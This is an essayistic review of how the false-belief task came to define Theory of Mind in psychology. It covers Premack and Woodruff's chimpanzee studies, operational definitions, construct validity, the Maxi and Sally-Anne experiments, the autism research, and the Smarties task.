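# Passing the test and having Theory of Mind: how a task came to define a capacity, in psychology and in the evaluation of language models

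## The false-belief task and what a test can show

Theory of Mind is the ability to attribute mental states (beliefs, wishes, intentions, knowledge) to oneself and others and to use them to predict behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper about a chimpanzee. Since the 1980s researchers have tested for the ability mostly with the false-belief task, which tells a short story in which someone's belief no longer matches reality and asks what that person will do or think. In the standard version, a doll called Anne moves a marble belonging to another doll, Sally, without Sally knowing, so Sally has a false belief about where it is. Researchers have given the task to children, to autistic people, in wordless form to infants and apes, and lately to language models.

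Researchers commonly conclude that anyone who answers correctly has Theory of Mind. Leslie (1994), one of the psychologists behind the Sally-Anne version, quickly draws this conclusion, saying that children of about four understand the story by attributing a false belief to Sally, and that Theory of Mind is the ability the story illustrates. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues describe false-belief tasks as the field's "gold standard" for 35 years, and the developmental psychologist Rakoczy calls them the "litmus test" for a full understanding of belief and desire. The litmus comparison is generous, because chemists have a theory of acids that explains why the paper turns red, and they have other ways to find out whether a liquid is an acid. Much of the dispute is about whether psychologists have anything comparable for Theory of Mind.

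### The Sally-Anne task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first false-belief task for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith made it simple enough for autistic children in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). Bloom and German (2000) note that this simpler version became the standard one.

An experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell them apart. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out and hides it in a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the belief question, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. The experimenter then asks a reality question ("Where is the marble really?") and a memory question ("Where was the marble in the beginning?") to check whether the child followed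 the story. If the child gets either of these wrong, the answer to the belief question is hard to interpret, even if it was correct.

The extra questions also reveal some fixed habits of answering. A child who always names the marble's current location gets the reality question right and the other two wrong, while one who always says "basket" gets only the reality question wrong. But a child who hears "Where will Sally look?" as "Where did Sally put it?" can answer all three questions correctly without considering what Sally believes, because "basket" is the right answer to both the memory and belief questions. To detect this mistake, the experimenter needs a true-belief control, a matching story in which Sally watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box.

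A child can also pass by guessing. With two places to choose from, a guess answers the belief question correctly half the time. The chance of a perfect score by luck falls to a quarter with two separate stories and an eighth with three. Luck is easier to rule out for a group. If twenty children all guess, about ten will pass, and fifteen or more will pass only about 2% of the time. However, young children who fail mostly do not guess. In a version where Jill's toy moves from a drawer to a cupboard, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports, younger children consistently answer that Jill will look in the cupboard, where the toy really is. Children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. Because children who fail usually make a systematic error, a pass is more informative than it would be if they were guessing.

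### Three readings of a pass

Theory of Mind is a construct, a psychological attribute that researchers infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. The Sally-Anne task is a procedure with dolls, a basket and a box. People who say "the child passes the task, so she has Theory of Mind" are inferring the construct from performance on the procedure, and they can mean three different things by it.

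On the most cautious reading, the evidential one, passing is evidence for the ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how often children without the ability also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that half the children in a nursery have Theory of Mind and always pass, while the rest guess. A child who passes one story then has a two-in-three probability of having the ability. If the children who lack it make the systematic error instead, and only one in ten of them passes, the probability rises to 91%. That figure depends on the one-in-ten pass rate, which researchers can't work out from the children's answers alone. They need some other way of knowing which children have the ability.

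The sufficiency reading makes the bolder claim that nobody passes without having Theory of Mind. This is still empirical and could be false. A child who had memorised the answer "basket" from an older brother, and understood nothing else about the story, would refute it.

On the definitional reading, having Theory of Mind consists in passing the task. The child who memorised the answer therefore has it, and there is no further question of whether a child who passes "really" understands belief. Few psychologists would accept so strong a view, but milder related views have a respectable history, and some people in the debate over language models still defend a behavioural standard for Theory of Mind.

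The inference that someone who fails the test lacks the ability needs its own support, because even if everyone who passes has the ability, many people who have it might fail. Bloom and German list what the task requires of a child besides the idea that beliefs can be false: following the actions of two characters, appreciating that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remembering both where the object was and where it is now. Psychologists call such requirements task demands. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) summarise the argument of those who think belief understanding begins in infancy, which is that the standard tasks mask this understanding by requiring self-control, working memory and a grasp of conversation that infants do not yet have. Moll and colleagues defend a position between the two camps, that children reach a full understanding of belief in steps. The argument from task demands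 does not settle whether infants have the ability, but it does mean that a wrong answer alone is not enough to conclude that a child lacks the concept.

Research on rats provides an example of the same mistake. Edward Tolman, an American psychologist of learning, measured a rat's demand for food by how many times it would cross an electrified grid to reach food. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) recounts Tolman's finding that the number of crossings rose until the rat had gone 48 hours without food, stayed about level until 96 hours, and then fell. If hunger is defined as the number of crossings, then a rat becomes less hungry after four days without food. Green attributes the plateau to a limit on how much the rat could run, and the later fall to weakness.

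### When the measurement was the meaning

The definitional reading became respectable through physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, had produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to ask what it meant to say that he had reached a given pressure. Relativity also troubled him, because Einstein had shown that "at the same time", said of two distant events, has no fixed meaning until someone specifies a way of judging it. Bridgman thought physicists could have avoided that shock by paying attention to what they did when they measured. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he concluded that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". An operational definition therefore gives the meaning of a concept by naming the procedure that measures it.

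Bridgman recognized that if a concept is the same thing as a set of operations, then two sets of operations are two concepts, and strictly each should have its own name. His example was length, which a surveyor can measure with a ruler or by triangulation. Using a ruler assumes that it keeps its size as it moves, while triangulation assumes that space obeys Euclid's geometry. By this reasoning, as Green explains, ruler length and triangulated length are different lengths. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman allowed physicists to keep one word if the methods gave the same numbers wherever both worked, but he regarded this as a practical convenience.

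Green reports that the philosopher L. J. Russell objected within a year. If length measured with a ruler and length measured by triangulation are separate concepts, their agreement means no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler against his chest both reading 37. Worse, two people using the same ruler would be measuring two things. Similarly, if Theory of Mind is strictly defined by the operations used to test it, the story about Sally's marble and the story about Jill's toy test two different abilities. It would then not be puzzling for a child to pass one and fail the other. Anyone who does find this puzzling is assuming that both stories measure the same ability, and so is no longer defining the ability by the test.

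Psychologists had been moving in this direction before Bridgman. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), a magazine article, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote the still-quoted line "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and offered it as a starting point, to hold until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He denied that any test measured pure intelligence. Each one also drew on some special ability, such as arithmetic, and psychologists inferred intelligence as the common factor from correlations between many tests. He also thought that a maze or a puzzle-box could not count as an intelligence test for an animal unless correlations established the connection. By that standard, a test that measures something in one population needs new evidence before psychologists can interpret it the same way in another.

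Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens turned the attitude into a programme. In two papers of 1935 he demanded that psychologists define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations, and he promised "the revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, found from archived comments on the drafts that Boring had written this phrase and others among the strongest in the papers. Hardcastle, in *S. S. Stevens and the Origins of Operationism*, reads the programme as a method for reaching agreement, which Stevens took to be the defining feature of science. The Sally-Anne task shares this advantage, because two laboratories that disagree about what belief is can still agree that a child pointed to the basket.

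But if researchers agree on a score by letting the test define the construct, the test is automatically valid, and nobody can ask whether it measures what it should or how to improve it. In 1945, a symposium in the *Psychological Review* asked psychologists and philosophers about this difficulty and about Bridgman's problem of whether two operations can define one construct. According to Green's table of the replies to the second question, Boring accepted a single construct once someone had established that the operations were equivalent, Bridgman warned that it was never safe to assume so, and Harold Israel, a critic of operationism, answered that it could only multiply concepts. B. F. Skinner, himself an operationist of sorts, wrote that Bridgman's original formula "cannot be taken literally", in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces from his *Cumulative Record*. Bridgman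 had already conceded in 1938 that the formula went too far when taken out of context, and he later complained that he had created a Frankenstein.

The vocabulary of operationism remained in use after the doctrine was abandoned. Green took some twenty textbooks on research design from two university libraries and found that nineteen treated operational definitions as central to good science, seventeen of them with little or no attention to the known problems. Much of this is harmless. The philosopher Uljana Feest, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that the more sophisticated operationists used such definitions provisionally, to specify what they would count as an indicator of what they were studying. A psychologist can reasonably write "by Theory of Mind we mean, in this study, a correct answer to the belief question", but it is a mistake to drop "in this study" and treat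 the definition as general.

### A network in place of a definition

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) offered psychologists another way to connect a test with what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl saw that for many attributes, such as anxiety, no single outside measure could serve as the standard for judging a test. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect it with other constructs, and some connect it with things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called this network of laws a nomological network, and no single observation in it defines the construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that evidence from checking the network's predictions supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct.

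Part of such a network for Theory of Mind would link the ability to several behaviors. A child who has it should predict Sally's search and Jill's too. The child should say "box" when Sally watched the move, should be able to explain afterwards why she went to an empty basket, and should expect a lie to work on someone who does not know the truth. These are things the ability should lead to, if the child is paying attention and understands the question, rather than the ability itself. Success across such different situations is stronger evidence of the ability than success on a dozen stories about marbles.

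Convergent validity is agreement between different tests meant to measure the same construct. Cronbach and Meehl expected such tests to correlate, and Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske soon formalized the idea in a matrix of correlations.

One example in the 1955 paper comes very close to Theory of Mind. Many studies had operationally defined "empathy" as a judge's success in predicting how someone he had observed only briefly would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affect how he sees anyone. A high score was therefore no evidence that he had read the cues this particular person gave, yet under the operational definition it was enough to settle that he had empathy.

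Cronbach and Meehl also argued that a test may still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with his score, but that it is a poor one if coaching raises only the score. The child who learned the answer "basket" from his brother is like a pupil whose score alone improved, as his performance elsewhere shows.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" treats validity as a matter of degree, which can sometimes be estimated numerically. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires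 some creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36%. On these estimates, the true share lies between 36% and 84%. The same reasoning applies to a false-belief score that correlates with vocabulary or memory, but only if the psychologist's theory treats Theory of Mind as independent of those things, which is open to argument.

A test can come to overrule the common-sense judgments that were originally used to check it. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. It then proved more regular than touch, physicists explained why, and today nobody corrects a thermometer reading by touch. A false-belief task could in principle come in the same way to overrule a parent's impression of what a child understands, but its authority would have to come from the relations researchers discovered by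 using it.

A failed prediction does not show which part of the network is wrong. If a child passes the Sally-Anne task but cannot see why a lie would fool anyone, the task may not measure Theory of Mind. It is also possible that the task does measure it and the theory was wrong to expect the ability to show up in the understanding of lies, or that the study of lying was badly designed. Cronbach and Meehl let the researcher choose which to revise but require new data afterward, since anyone can change a theory to fit results they already have. They write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same Sally-Anne scores might support a conclusion about four-year-olds as a group but not one about a particular child.

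Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's networks are vague and full of gaps, which makes the constructs vague too. Green adds that they relied on a positivist picture of how words relate to things, which philosophers have since abandoned. For Theory of Mind, the bigger problem is probably that people can validate a test publicly only if they accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and one who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. Researchers could differ over Theory of Mind in the same way. One might mean reliable prediction of what people will do, and another a grasp of beliefs as representations that can be wrong. They could watch the same child point to the basket and agree on the score,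 but still disagree about what capacity the child has.

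## 1978 to 1983: a test built to rule out simpler explanations

The false-belief task started as a proposal for settling an argument about one chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff argued in "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" (1978) that she understood what people in a set of films wanted and knew. Three philosophers replied in the same journal that she might have given the same answers without any such understanding, and they suggested experiments to distinguish the two possibilities. In 1983 Wimmer and Perner turned those suggestions into a story for children.

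### Sarah and the photographs

Premack and Woodruff defined Theory of Mind broadly, as attributing mental states such as purpose, knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and because anyone who infers them can use them to predict behaviour. They wanted to show that a chimpanzee attributed any mental states at all before asking whether her theory was complete, or even accurate.

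In the 1910s Wolfgang Köhler put food out of chimpanzees' reach and watched how they got it. Premack and Woodruff instead showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah someone else facing that problem. Sarah had learned a simplified visual language in their laboratory, had taken cognitive tests five days a week for ten years, and had watched a lot of commercial television. Premack and Woodruff made four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get some bananas. In the first, the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in the second they lay outside the cage. In the third, a box blocked his reach, and in the fourth, cement blocks weighed the box down.

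A trainer played a tape, froze the last five seconds and gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. He then left the room so that he could not give away the answer with a glance. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell, and the trainer returned to tell her whether she was right. She saw each tape six times and chose correctly on 21 of the 24 trials. Someone guessing would do that well in about one of every 7,000 sets of 24 trials.

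Sarah made all three errors on the problem with the cement blocks, which had also been the hardest for Köhler's apes. Premack and Woodruff suspected that an animal as strong as a chimpanzee does not see why anyone would unload a box before moving it. Sarah got this problem wrong three times in a row and then right three times, so she could have learned the answer from the trainer's comments. She was right from the first trial on the other three problems.

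### Matching, association and empathy

Sarah was clearly not guessing, but she might have been matching objects in the photographs to objects in the films. Premack and Woodruff had guarded against this by including the same objects in every scene. They also made a second set of tapes, in which one actor struggled to get out of a locked cage and another shivered beside a heater that had gone out. Sarah chose a key for the first and a burning paper wick for the second, though neither picture looks like its film. She made no errors on this set. She made one error in eight when choosing between versions of the same object, such as an intact, a twisted and a broken key.

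Association was harder to exclude. On this account, Sarah recognises part of a familiar sequence and picks the picture that completes it. She had climbed on things in her own cage to reach the ceiling, and she had often watched trainers light the heater. Premack and Woodruff admitted that they could not yet "convincingly rule out generalization" from such experiences, though they expected other evidence to count against it. They thought expectations come from association in familiar situations and from a theory in new ones. This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether Sarah's situation was familiar or new.

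She might also have put herself in the man's place and chosen what she would do there. Premack and Woodruff called this empathy and regarded it as a partial Theory of Mind, because Sarah would still be attributing a purpose to the man, though not any knowledge. They reasoned that if she was doing this, it should make no difference who the man was. They made new tapes with two actors: Keith, her favourite trainer, and a man they called Bill, for whom she had shown no affection. For each tape, Sarah could choose a good outcome or a bad one, such as the actor falling over the box. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith, but only twice out of eight for Bill.

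She might simply have preferred some pictures to others. To test this, the experimenters ran a final round using only Bill's tapes. They offered her a good outcome and two bad ones that she had previously found about equally attractive. Only one of the bad outcomes was related to the tape. She chose a bad outcome ten times out of twelve, and nine of those ten times it was the one related to the tape.

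This counts against empathy, but it also makes the first experiment harder to interpret. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah might have been choosing what she would like to see happen to each man. If so, she was expressing wishes about Bill, and perhaps about Keith, which she could do without any opinion about what either man believed. Their one direct test of whether she would credit different people with different knowledge compared her choices for a four-year-old girl and a woman on the same six tasks. Sarah chose the correct solution five times out of six for each. Premack and Woodruff then recalled that children of about that age can do all six tasks.

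"No single experiment can be all things to all objections," they wrote, and much of the paper describes experiments in progress or planned. One used 100 opaque containers, only one of which held food, and two bad advisers. The adviser in the red hat had watched someone hide the food and always pointed to a wrong container. The adviser in the green hat had seen nothing and guessed. Their advice is about equally useless, so a chimpanzee that resented only the liar would be reacting to what that adviser knew and intended.

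### What the philosophers proposed

Sarah presumably liked bananas too, and knew how to get them. She could therefore have solved the man's problem as if it were her own, without thinking about his mind. The Open University describes this as the key point that several commentators made independently. To show that an observer is reasoning about someone else's mental states, an experimenter needs a case where those states differ from the observer's own.

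Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, granted for the sake of argument that Sarah was predicting what the man would do, and asked why she could not have done it "by purely behavioural computations". She might have predicted his next action directly from what she saw, without considering what he thought. Bennett argued that psychologists may credit her with beliefs about beliefs only if predicting his actions directly would require a much more complex inference. He could not tell whether it would, because he did not know what information Sarah had used.

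He therefore suggested asking a narrower question, such as whether the man knows that this heater is unplugged. The answer depends on what the man has just seen, which an experimenter can control, unlike the lifetime of experience that determines whether he knows heaters need plugging in. While Sarah watched, someone could turn the key when the man was looking away, or take away the box behind a screen. The experimenter could then vary her evidence about the man's beliefs one piece at a time. A purely behavioural rule would need additions to cover screens, turned heads and each new variation, while the rule that he acts on what he believes would need none.

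Ten years later, Bennett stated the principle more generally in *Thoughts about Thoughts*. Suppose an animal expects another animal to respond to its action in a certain way. There is a case for saying that it thinks about the other's mind if no simpler explanation exists for this expectation than two beliefs: that its action will put the other animal into a certain mental state, and that this state will lead to the response. Bennett added that fully justifying this conclusion would also require evidence that the animal had had a chance to learn both things.

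Bennett also rejected Premack and Woodruff's guess that animals attribute wants before they attribute knowledge. He thought this was impossible if the animals work from behaviour, because a man's jumping under a ceiling is evidence that he wants bananas only if he thinks there are bananas up there. Bennett disliked the use of photographs in the experiments with Sarah, because nobody could be sure what she took her task to be. He preferred to put her in a situation where her best action depended on what a cooperative partner was about to do, so that she would reveal her prediction by pursuing her own ends. He conceded that turning this into a workable experiment might take an enormous amount of work.

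Dennett's example came from a puppet show, which Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) describe in *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations*. Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside, but the children watching know she has slipped out and "squeal in anticipatory delight". Their delight is hard to explain unless they realise that Punch is mistaken. Dennett wanted a test as natural as this, ideally without words. According to the notes to his interview on Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, he thought verbal questions would make the results impossible to interpret.

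Harman's proposal is the closest to the later task. As *Three decades of False Belief Task* (Balmaceda, 2016) describes it, one chimpanzee sees another watch a banana go into an opaque container. While the second chimpanzee is distracted, the banana is moved to a similar container nearby. Harman argued that the first chimpanzee has a conception of belief if it expects the second to look in the original container. The Sally-Anne task has the same structure, with Sally's basket and Anne's box as the two containers.

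### Why the belief has to be false

Harman's banana example illustrates two hypotheses about how an observer predicts what another chimpanzee will do. The observer may predict from what the other chimpanzee believes, or it may ignore beliefs and expect animals that want food to go where the food is.

| What the other chimpanzee saw | Prediction from its belief | Prediction from reality |
|---|---|---|
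| It watched the banana move (true belief) | Second container | Second container |
| It missed the move (false belief) | First container | Second container |

When the belief is true, both observers make the same prediction, so correct answers, however many, give no reason to favour one hypothesis over the other. The predictions differ only when the belief is false. Nothing in Sarah's films suggested that the man was wrong about where the bananas were, so none of them could distinguish between the two hypotheses.

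True-belief stories are still useful as a control for detecting children who give the same answer whatever the character believes. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) explain that researchers originally included these stories to check that young children who failed the false-belief version could at least follow the story. Three-year-olds typically pass when the character has watched the object being moved and fail when she has not.

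One rival explanation fits both rows. An observer who has learned that animals look for food where they last saw it will say "second container" in the top row and "first container" in the bottom one. This simple rule refers to seeing but not to belief. To exclude it, an experimenter would need Bennett's longer series of cases, including some in which a belief comes from something other than sight, such as being told. Even then, a sceptic could extend the behavioural rule to cover each new case. Halina, in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, argues that this is just a version of a general sceptical problem about theories, and that psychologists need not solve it before they can have evidence that animals read minds. That seems right about endless extensions of the rule, but the original "last saw it" rule is a specific and plausible rival, and one story with two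 containers does not exclude it.

### Maxi and the chocolate

Wimmer and Perner took up the commentators' idea in "Beliefs about beliefs", a paper in *Cognition*. In their general procedure, as quoted by Balmaceda, the child and another person both observe a state of affairs, which then changes unexpectedly while the other person is away. The child now knows that things have changed and that the other person still believes they are as before.

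In Wimmer and Perner's story, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and leaves. While he is out, his mother moves it to another cupboard. When Maxi comes back, the child being tested has to indicate where he will look for the chocolate. The experimenters acted this out on a small stage with cardboard figures and boxes. Balmaceda reports a sample of 36 Austrian children aged four to nine. Wimmer and Perner's abstract, which appears on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, describes more than one group of children, with ages from three to nine, so the 36 were probably the first of several samples.

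Each child saw two such sketches and had to answer both correctly to pass. The abstract gives these results:

| Age | Correct on both sketches |
|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0% |
| 4 to 6 | 57% |
| 6 to 9 | 86% |

The youngest children's score of zero suggests that they were following a wrong rule rather than guessing. Forgetting does not explain most of the errors made by the middle group, the four- to six-year-olds. They had forgotten where the chocolate was at first in only about 20% of these cases. In the rest, they remembered the original cupboard but still did not expect Maxi to go there.

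The story then continues in one of two ways. In one version, Maxi's brother also wants the chocolate, and Maxi intends to mislead him. In the other, his grandfather asks where it is, and Maxi intends to tell him the truth. Maxi wrongly believes the chocolate is still in the first cupboard, so to deceive his brother he will name the second, where it actually is. To help his grandfather he will name the first, which is empty.

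This was a clever addition because it tests whether a correct answer to the first question reflected any understanding. A child who had only fixed on the first cupboard would wrongly have Maxi send his brother there too. Children who had correctly predicted Maxi's search also got these questions right 85% of the time, whatever their age. They seem to have used Maxi's belief to work out what he would say. The "last saw it" rule could not have given them the answer unless they also had some idea of how people mislead one another.

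Another group of children heard a more elaborate story in which two characters wanted incompatible things and one of them said something that served that character's own goal. The children had to infer that the statement was deceptive. Four- to five-year-olds correctly called it a lie only 28% of the time, and five- to six-year-olds 94% of the time. Wimmer and Perner concluded that the ability to relate different people's states of knowledge emerges and becomes firmly established between about four and six years of age.

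Two years later Baron-Cohen and colleagues described the study as a convincing demonstration that an explicit Theory of Mind was "well within the capacity of the normal four-year-old". That was generous, since more than two-fifths of the four- to six-year-olds had failed, and Balmaceda reports that most of the four- and five-year-olds in the sample of 36 answered wrongly. The results show that some children of that age have the ability, but offer much less support for treating four as the age at which children in general acquire it.

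### What a wrong answer left open

By the commentators' argument, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A correct prediction about Maxi is informative because a child who predicted from reality would have chosen the other cupboard. Bloom and German accept this, although they argue against using the task as a general test of Theory of Mind. They write that it would be "big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee succeeded. But task demands can also explain a failure, and Wimmer and Perner's memory check addresses only one such explanation, forgetting.

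A small pilot study shows how hard they are to separate. Counihan (2002), in *What do four-year-olds have in common with Frege?*, describes a game of hide-and-seek that she and David Wood played with Dutch preschoolers, nearly all under four. A teacher left the room and each child hid in a play tent with an experimenter. When asked whether the teacher had seen them hide, all but one child correctly said no, some with evident delight. When asked where the teacher thought they were, almost all said "here" or "in the tent".

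They may not have connected what the teacher saw with what she believed. They may also have thought teachers know everything, or heard the question as "Where are we?" Counihan says the experiment could not distinguish between such explanations. But it does show that a child can know what someone has missed and still fail.

When Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett finally tried something like Dennett's puppet-show test, they found signs of understanding in children too young to pass the standard task. They showed 2.5-year-olds short plays in which, for example, Cookie Monster leaves his cookies in a box and another puppet interferes with them. Raters who could not see or hear the play looked for tension in the child's face, such as a bitten lip, as the owner came back for the box.

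In the first experiment, the children were about as tense when the owner had watched the damage as when she had not, possibly because the other puppet had acted out of malice and the children felt sorry for the owner. When Moll and colleagues made the damage accidental, children showed tension in 44% of false-belief trials and 6% of true-belief trials. They also showed more tension over an owner who was mistaken about what was in the box than over one who did not know. Each comparison included only 16 children, and the difference between false-belief and true-belief trials appeared only after the experimenters changed the story. Still, this is the kind of evidence Dennett had asked for, and a test that relies on questions could not have produced it.

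Premack and Woodruff's 1978 definition of Theory of Mind covered wanting, liking and pretending as well as believing, and nothing in the argument that year reduced it to understanding false belief. A three-year-old who expects Maxi to go straight to the cupboard where the chocolate is may well be reasoning that he wants chocolate, which would already mean attributing a mental state to him. The commentators chose false belief because it separates two hypotheses cleanly. That makes it useful in an experiment, but it doesn't show that a child who lacks the idea of a false belief understands nothing about other minds.

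Philosophers disagree about whether understanding belief requires understanding that beliefs can be false. According to *Awareness of Belief*, Dennett thought someone could be aware of another person's beliefs without understanding this. Donald Davidson held that nobody can even have a belief without knowing that it might be wrong. If Davidson was right, a child who really cannot grasp error has no grasp of belief at all, while on Dennett's view she may understand a good deal about it. The question matters for chimpanzees too. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of research on Premack and Woodruff's question and declined to give a simple yes or no. They concluded, for the time being, that chimpanzees understand others in terms of what they perceive and are trying to do, without a full human-like psychology of belief and desire.

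## 1985 to 2004: the task becomes the definition, and the first objections

Wimmer and Perner had built a test to find out when children understand belief. Two years later, Baron-Cohen and colleagues used it to explain autism. They started from Leslie's theory of why autistic children find pretend play and getting on with people hard. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has to keep the pretence apart from what she knows about bananas. Similarly, a child who understands where Sally thinks the marble is has to keep Sally's thought apart from what he knows. Leslie proposed that both depend on "second-order representations", which represent someone's attitude to a situation as well as the situation itself. Autistic children who could not form these would have trouble with pretending and with people, however intelligent they were, and would also fail the false-belief task.

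### Sixteen children out of twenty

The experimenters compared autistic children with children who had Down's syndrome and with typically developing preschoolers. They measured mental age, the age at which an average child gets the same test score, in the first two groups and assumed that it roughly matched actual age in the preschoolers.

| Group | Children | Average age | Average nonverbal mental age | Average verbal mental age | Passed both times |
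|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 9 years 3 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 5 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | – | – | 23 (85%) |

Every child saw the Sally-Anne story twice, and the second time the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket. All 61 children answered the reality and memory questions correctly both times. The 16 autistic children who failed pointed both times to where the marble really was, so they were not guessing and had not lost track of the story. Low general ability could not explain their answers either, because the children with Down's syndrome had lower mental ages and nearly all passed. That success is a little odd, since typically developing children under three mostly fail. Perhaps ten years of living with other people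 had taught these children something that a vocabulary test does not measure.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues reported that 16 of the 20 autistic children "failed the Belief Question". Within a few paragraphs they made a much larger claim, that "autistic children as a group fail to employ a theory of mind", which they wished to explain as "an inability to represent mental states". By the end of the discussion they claimed to have "demonstrated a cognitive deficit". They had treated a wrong answer first as a failure to use an ability and then as the lack of one. In the abstract, they left out the four who passed and wrote of the autistic children that "they alone failed to impute beliefs to others".

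The inference had support from Leslie's theory, which had predicted the result, and from the design, which excluded several more mundane explanations. But the control questions could not show how the children had understood the words "Where will Sally look?", and the study did not test whether they would also have trouble with a similar problem that did not involve beliefs. The conclusion, shortened to the claim that autistic people lack a Theory of Mind, became one of the best-known in psychology, and Gernsbacher and Yergeau have since disputed it at length.

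### The autistic children who passed

The four autistic children who passed were between ten and sixteen years old and did not stand out on any measure the experimenters had. Other autistic children who were at least as old and had at least as high a mental age failed. The four are unlikely to have passed by luck, because guessing would have led some autistic children to get one answer right and one wrong, but none did. Baron-Cohen and colleagues wrote that these four "may be able to employ a theory of mind" and deserved further study. They predicted that the four would be capable of pretend play, and that their social difficulties would differ in kind from those of the autistic children who failed.

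The paper treats 16 failures as establishing an inability, but takes four passes to show only that some children "may" have the ability. This hedging is the wrong way round, since a pass on this task is stronger evidence than a failure.

The passes also posed a problem for the explanation of autism. Every autistic child has social difficulties, because the diagnosis requires them. If four of these children had a Theory of Mind, then lacking one could not explain their difficulties. One possible answer was that they had acquired the ability late and only in part. In 1989 Baron-Cohen tested ten autistic people who had passed the simpler task on a second-order task, which asks what one character thinks another character thinks, and none of them passed. However, the original second-order story was long and the question was convoluted. When other researchers simplified the task, almost half of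 the preschoolers they tested could answer correctly and say why, so failing the original may have had as much to do with memory and grammar as with Theory of Mind.

In 1992 Dermot Bowler reported that adults with Asperger's syndrome, then a separate diagnosis, did about as well on second-order tasks as his comparison groups, even though they had marked social difficulties. In 1995 Francesca Happé pooled results from several studies and found that typically developing children had an even chance of passing the standard tasks at a verbal mental age of about four, while autistic children needed a verbal mental age of about nine. Her result suggests that many autistic people eventually pass, and that when they do is closely related to their language ability.

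Researchers who wanted to keep the original explanation suggested that able autistic people work out the answer by deliberate reasoning, too slowly for it to help in a conversation. They may be right, but this means giving up the idea that anyone who passes must have the ordinary ability, and the same doubt would then apply to a four-year-old who passes. The case for a specific difficulty in autism always rested on more than the Sally-Anne task. By the end of the 1990s, Baron-Cohen had a list of 21 tests that researchers had tried with autistic people, and he read most of the results as showing the same pattern.

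### Pencils in a Smarties tube

Perner, Leekam and Wimmer added the other standard version of the task in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), whose subtitle is "The case for a conceptual deficit". An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a British chocolate sweet, and asks what is inside. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube, shows the child that it contains pencils, puts them back and closes it. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was in the tube when she first saw it, or what a friend who has not looked inside will think is in it. Barreau and Morton report in *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (1999) that 70% of three-year-olds answer "pencils" when asked about their own earlier belief.

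Perner, Leekam and Wimmer proposed that three-year-olds are missing a concept. They considered three other explanations: children might forget essential facts, fail to understand the everyday expectations that lead people to a false belief, or misinterpret the question. The Smarties task makes the second explanation hard to defend, because the child has just been fooled by the same kind of expectation herself.

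Memory is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Children asked what they *said* was in the tube, less than ten seconds after they said it, apparently give the same wrong answer as when asked what they thought. Barreau and Morton found it strange that a three-year-old who can describe last month's outing cannot recall her own last remark. They suggested that young children can hold only a little information at once, so "there are pencils in the tube" overwrites "there are Smarties in the tube" before it reaches lasting memory.

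There was already some evidence for this kind of problem. In an experiment by Freeman and Lacohée, children who said "Smarties" put a picture of Smarties into a postbox before they saw the pencils. Most of them could then say what they had originally thought, while posting a picture of a cartoon character made little difference. In one of Lacohée's studies, 86% of children answered correctly after posting a picture of Smarties, compared with 44% of those who had a real Smartie and 30% of those who had no help. Some children insisted that they had expected pencils even as they ate the chocolate.

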